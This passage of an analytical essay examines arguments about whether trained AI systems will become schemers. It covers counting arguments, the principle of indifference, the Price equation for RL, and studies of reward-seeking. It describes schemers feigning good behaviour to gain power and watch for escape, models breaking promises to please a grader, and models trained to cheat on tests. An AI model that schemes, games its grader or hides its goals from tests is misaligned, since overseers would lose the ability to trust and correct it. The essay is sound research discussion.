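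The formula assumes that a single error ruins the result and that the model never corrects its errors. If a check after each step instead catches 99 percent of errors and the model repeats the steps that fail, the error rate per step falls to about one in 10,000, and the whole calculation succeeds about 90 percent of the time. In mathematics, a proof checker can catch practically every invalid step. Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) that OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem that month, and that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that transformers' limits put long and difficult reasoning out of reach, though it doesn't contradict any of the theorems about transformers.

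A weaker version of the argument concerns only reasoning that a model doesn't write down. If hard problems force a model to write out its steps, people can read those steps and notice when something is wrong. Repeated squaring without tools does seem to require written steps. But many hard problems don't need a long sequence of steps, or allow shortcuts like the one for the cups, and training can teach a network to skip steps it once had to write. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. The number of layers limits how many steps a model can take in one pass, but how much it can work out in those steps also depends on what it has learned.

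## Counting arguments about the goals AI systems will have

A network that fits its training examples could compute any of a huge number of functions on other inputs. Similarly, an AI system that behaves well in training could have any of a huge number of goals, only a few of which its developers intended. Some people conclude that a trained AI will probably have a goal that nobody wanted.

People who make counting arguments about AI goals worry most about *scheming*, behaving well in training to gain power later. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has a reason to please its developers while they can still change it or switch it off. It would then behave just like an AI with the intended goal, so ordinary tests might not reveal the difference.

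### The strict and the hazy argument

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sets out the argument using an AI that developers reward for collecting gold coins. Training scores its behaviour over a limited period, called an episode. Four kinds of AI could earn a high reward:

| Kind of AI | What it wants | Why it collects the coins |
|---|---|---|
| "training saint" | gold coins in this episode | it wants them |
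| AI with a slightly wrong goal | something that nearly always comes with the coins, such as round gold things | the coins are round and gold |
| reward seeker | a high reward in this episode | coins bring reward |
| schemer | almost anything in the long term | doing well now helps it gain power later |

A schemer can have almost any goal, because wanting paperclips, staples or happiness would each give it the same reason to collect coins for now. Other kinds of AI need fairly specific goals. The *strict counting argument* is that most possible AIs that earn a high reward are therefore schemers, so gradient descent will probably produce one, other things being equal.

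Carlsmith doubts this inference, because it treats every individual AI as equally likely when training may favour one kind over another. If Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still go to a Mexican one because he prefers the food. Training can also overcome enormous odds. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer goals for every other goal that earns a high reward, and each step of gradient descent can halve the number of goals still in play. A hundred extra steps would then cancel the odds, which isn't many in a large training run. (These steps help only if schemers earn less reward than other AIs, or if gradient descent has more trouble reaching them.)

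Carlsmith gives more weight to a *hazy counting argument*. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for an AI to scheme and still earn a high reward, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids them all, we should take the possibility seriously. He calls this argument unprincipled and informal, and says he would love a better version. After weighing many other considerations, he put the chance of scheming at about 25 percent if developers use standard methods to train an AI that pursues goals, understands its own training and is somewhat more capable than people.

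### The space of all minds

Gyges finds a much more confident version in Yudkowsky's writings. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky considered all the minds that could be specified in a trillion bits or less. A claim that every such mind has some property has about 2^(1 trillion) chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has the property has as many chances to be true.

The counting argument is weaker than it looks, even as an argument about what is possible. A threshold unit with two inputs has about 280 trillion possible settings, and none of them computes XOR. It is still plausible that a very intelligent system could want almost anything, since people already want a great variety of strange things, but this doesn't tell us which minds anyone will build.

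In 2013, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function (a rule for ranking outcomes) would do nothing we consider worthwhile with the galaxy. This is probably true, but nobody plans to generate an AI's utility function at random. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call it "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature AI's preferences will match ours, however people train it. Gyges argues that such confidence makes sense only for something like a random draw from a vast space. Developers instead start from existing models and data people produced, and they can study each model before building the next.

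Gyges is right that the size of the space can't justify this confidence. But data about people can teach an AI what people value without making it share those values. A schemer, too, would need to understand what its developers want in order to pretend to want the same. Yudkowsky has also argued that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour will. Gyges considers this a better argument, though still a counting argument. But it is at least partly a prediction about training, which experiments can test.

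### The same reasoning predicts overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) answers the strict argument with a parody: there are far more ways to overfit (to fit the training examples but fail on new ones) than to generalize, so training should produce a network that overfits.

Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add two four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training problems perfectly. They report that the share of these functions that gets more than half of the other problems right was too small for their software to compute. By a rough calculation, it is one in 10^185,000,000. The trained network still generalized to new problems.

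An experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues rules out the explanation that networks can't represent functions that fail on new examples. Their networks, deliberately poisoned like Scherlis and Belrose's image classifier, got nearly every training example right but did no better than chance on new ones. The settings of these networks were often close to ones that ordinary training passed through before reaching 98.5 percent accuracy on new examples.

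The parody shows that the strict argument is invalid as it stands. Even if schemers outnumber other high-scoring AIs by as much as overfitting functions outnumber functions that generalize, training might still reliably avoid schemers.

### Bertrand's chord

Both the strict argument and its parody rely on the *principle of indifference*, which says that if we have no reason to favour any of the possible outcomes, we should give them all the same probability. This works for dice because manufacturers design them to land on each side equally often. It fails when there is more than one natural way to list the outcomes.

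In 1889, the mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a famous problem about an equilateral triangle whose corners all lie on a circle. He asked how likely a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is to be longer than a side of the triangle. Each side is half a radius from the centre, so a chord is longer than a side if it passes closer to the centre than that.

| What we choose uniformly at random | When the chord is longer than a side | Probability |
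|---|---|---|
| both ends of the chord | if one end is at a corner of the triangle, the other has to fall on the third of the circle between the other two corners | 1/3 |
| the chord's distance from the centre | the distance has to be less than half the radius | 1/2 |
| the chord's midpoint, anywhere inside the circle | the midpoint has to fall in a smaller circle with half the radius and so a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

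All three calculations are correct. The question has no single answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord, and knowing nothing about the method is no reason to prefer one of the answers.

The same problem arises with a "random" AI that earns a high reward. If Carlsmith's four kinds of AI are equally likely, the chance of a schemer is 1/4. If "schemer" and "not a schemer" are equally likely, the chance is 1/2. If every possible goal is equally likely, the chance is almost 1.

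A defender of the strict argument needs a reason to count goals instead of something else. The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes applying the principle only to whatever explains the other variables. If an AI's goal explains its behaviour, we should count goals, and the parody fails because it counts behaviours. Belrose and Pope reject this because they think an AI learns many habits that depend on the situation, and "goal" is a label that people may attach to the resulting behaviour. They also doubt that training would produce an AI with a separate "slot" for its goal, since such an AI would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal in case someone gave it a different one.

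Carlsmith replied that explicit goals do explain some behaviour. People buy tickets to New York because they want to go there, and an AI that plans its actions could work in a similar way. That seems right, but it doesn't support the strict argument, because goals can explain behaviour even if some goals are more likely than others.

### How much survives the objections

The parody has limits too. Carlsmith returned to Bob, who lives in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses. Counting suggests that Bob spent last weekend at the cinema, but he went golfing. We can infer that Bob likes golf, but almost nothing about which restaurant he will choose. Similarly, we can infer from networks not overfitting that training favours some functions over others. To draw a conclusion about scheming, we would also need to know which properties training favours and whether schemers have them.

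Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Refuting an argument for scheming can't justify such a low figure, which requires evidence that training makes schemers unlikely. They do offer some evidence of this. For example, they argue that training tends to produce networks whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. But capable language models already respond to subtle signs. Adding the word "not" to an instruction can reverse what a model should do, and good models handle this easily.

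It also took researchers a long time to learn how to train networks that generalize. Anyone who tried before they had found good methods would have seen plenty of overfitting, and we may likewise not yet know how to train AI systems that don't scheme. Peleg and Hein's experiments give this argument some support, since badly scaled starting weights alone lowered accuracy on new images from 96 to 84 percent. But Zhang and colleagues' networks generalized to new photographs without the usual techniques for discouraging memorization, so those techniques can't fully explain generalization.

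A more important difference is that researchers can easily measure overfitting. They test a network on new examples and keep whatever methods improve the result. A schemer would try to do well on tests of its goals, so the same trial and error could select methods that merely hide the problem.

Some defenders of counting arguments say they never meant to count all goals equally. In the discussion under Belrose and Pope's post, one participant argues that a sensible count gives simpler descriptions more weight. Among programs of a fixed length, more match a short description, because it leaves more bits free to take any value. A count weighted this way doesn't predict overfitting, since functions that generalize tend to be simple. It could still favour schemers, because "has some goal or other" is a shorter description than "has this particular goal".

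Another participant asks what counting adds once the conclusion depends on how the possibilities are weighted. Suppose a biased coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost all guesses about its bias are wrong, yet we can be confident that it lands on heads about 60 percent of the time. For neural networks, a function's weight depends on its volume in parameter space and how easily gradient descent reaches it. Nobody can calculate either for the goals of a future AI.

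A common response is that it doesn't matter how we weight the possible goals, because friendly goals are rare under every reasonable measure. This rarity would be decisive only if it persisted after we took training into account. Friendly goals are surely rare before training, since random settings almost never produce a friendly AI. But random settings almost never produce a working chatbot either, and developers train chatbots all the time. Similarly, most conceivable animals with the intelligence of a mouse probably have no legs, but legs are common in real animals because evolution favoured them.

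The hazy counting argument is still some evidence, however. Carlsmith points out that an AI could also game its training because it wants the staff who built it to get a raise. We don't take this possibility seriously, partly because it requires one very particular goal. Scheming would be less of a concern if it required one too. That many goals could lead to scheming is a reason to investigate it, but doesn't justify a confident estimate of how likely it is.

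### A simple goal can be the wrong one

Networks favour simple functions, but another goal may be just as simple as the intended one and fit the training data equally well. Some people leave out this possibility when they argue for the opposite conclusion, that training should produce the intended behaviour because it is often simple.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and when the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it. Both "go right" and "get the coin" are simple goals that had earned the full reward in training. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just a couple of percent of the training episodes, the agent learned to go for the coin.

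This result is a problem both for pessimists who rely on counting and for optimists who rely on simplicity. A vast number of bizarre rules fit the training episodes, even when a few episodes had randomly placed coins. The agent learned none of these rules. With or without the randomly placed coins, it learned a rule that a person might have guessed, but without them it learned the wrong one.

Brown and Young (2026) study this problem on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks, tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and identified salient features as one factor that drives the outcome.

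Simplicity could even favour schemers. Almost any long-term goal will do for a schemer, so training could produce one with a very simple goal. But Carlsmith estimates that a simpler goal would free up very little of a model's capacity, because a capable AI has to understand concepts such as honesty and reward whatever its goal is. If 1 percent of the model's capacity represents 10,000 such concepts, each takes up a millionth of the total.

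A schemer also has to do extra reasoning to work out that good behaviour serves its goal, and to keep checking whether it could escape. If the first part takes ten of the 10,000 sequential steps that a model can do for each input, it uses 0.1 percent of the model's computation, which is 1,000 times the share of capacity that the simpler goal saves. Carlsmith calls this a toy calculation, and guesses that the disadvantage of scheming is larger than the benefit.

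The advantage shrinks if a model can reason at length. A 96-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens can take 960,000 steps, and ten steps are about 0.001 percent of that. Ten steps are still ten times the saving, but either amount could be too small to affect what training selects.

### How a trait spreads in training

We can also study directly what makes a goal or habit more common during reinforcement learning. Biologists describe the spread of a trait in a population with the *Price equation*, which researchers now apply to AI training. Its simplest form is

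change in average trait = Cov(w, s) / average of w

Here, s measures how strongly an output shows the trait, and w is the factor by which training multiplies that output's probability. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to have a higher w.

Suppose 10 percent of a model's outputs show some trait, and each training step makes those outputs 1.2 times as likely relative to the others. The share rises to 11.8 percent after one step and to about 91 percent after 25. A trait that starts in one in a million outputs reaches half of them after 76 steps, and one that starts in one in a billion takes only 38 more. Under steady selection, even enormous differences in how common traits are at the start have little effect on the outcome, as long as the trait appears often enough for training to reinforce it.

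If schemers earn exactly the same reward as other AIs, the covariance is zero, and this kind of selection makes them neither rarer nor more common. Carlsmith's hundred steps wouldn't help in that case. So it is more useful to ask whether scheming lowers an AI's reward than how many possible schemers there are.

A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which the reward depended on the quality of each action. In the simulation, a separate trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. The Price equation tracked these changes closely.

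Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread. Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. In the toy mathematical model from the forum post *Physics of RL*, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at first.

Suppose 1,000 training steps are divided equally among 100 environments. A trick that works in only one environment gains from ten steps. If each of those steps makes it 1.2 times as common relative to the alternatives, it ends up about six times as common relative to them as it was at the start. A strategy of working out what the grader wants can gain from all 1,000 steps. More variety removed the coin agent's shortcut, but it could make this more general shortcut more common.

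### Who the model tries to please

A reward seeker behaves as intended whenever the grader (the program or model that scores its outputs) rewards the intended behaviour, so more training examples of this kind can't distinguish it from a model that has the intended goal. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

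They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. According to one set, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been less reliable, because the model might not have believed it or might have realized it was being tested.

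Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run that aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| earlier in training | 40 | 24 |
| late in training | 87 | 9 |

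The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

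These results count against the expectation that training will produce the intended goal by default, but they don't support the strict counting argument either. Wanting reward is a specific goal, so if counting goals were a good guide, it should be extremely rare compared with all the possible schemers. Training seems to have pushed o3 towards wanting reward because that goal leads to high reward in so many tasks.

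However, the experiment can't rule out scheming. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it seeks reward for its own sake or to protect some other goal, so a schemer that believed a grader was watching could get the same score.

It is also unclear how general the effect is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce the effect, but nobody has tested this explanation.

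### How far good behaviour carries over

If reinforcement learning can spread reward-seeking, it may also spread better traits. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). They trained models on realistic situations in areas such as health, science and education, rewarding traits like truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. This led to broad improvements on several tests of alignment.

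In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with an open model, GPT-OSS-20B. After training, the model showed more of the beneficial traits in areas outside its training, and it was harder to corrupt by telling it to play a harmful character. The effect was much weaker in the other models they tried. They suspect that their artificial training data weren't good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

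Researchers at Anthropic have also had mixed results. Jack Lindsey writes in "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The choice of training data can make a large difference to what a model learns. In "Teaching Claude Why" (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tested older Claude models on fictional ethical dilemmas. Training a model to advise people on their own dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the model's score, but not its results in separate audits.
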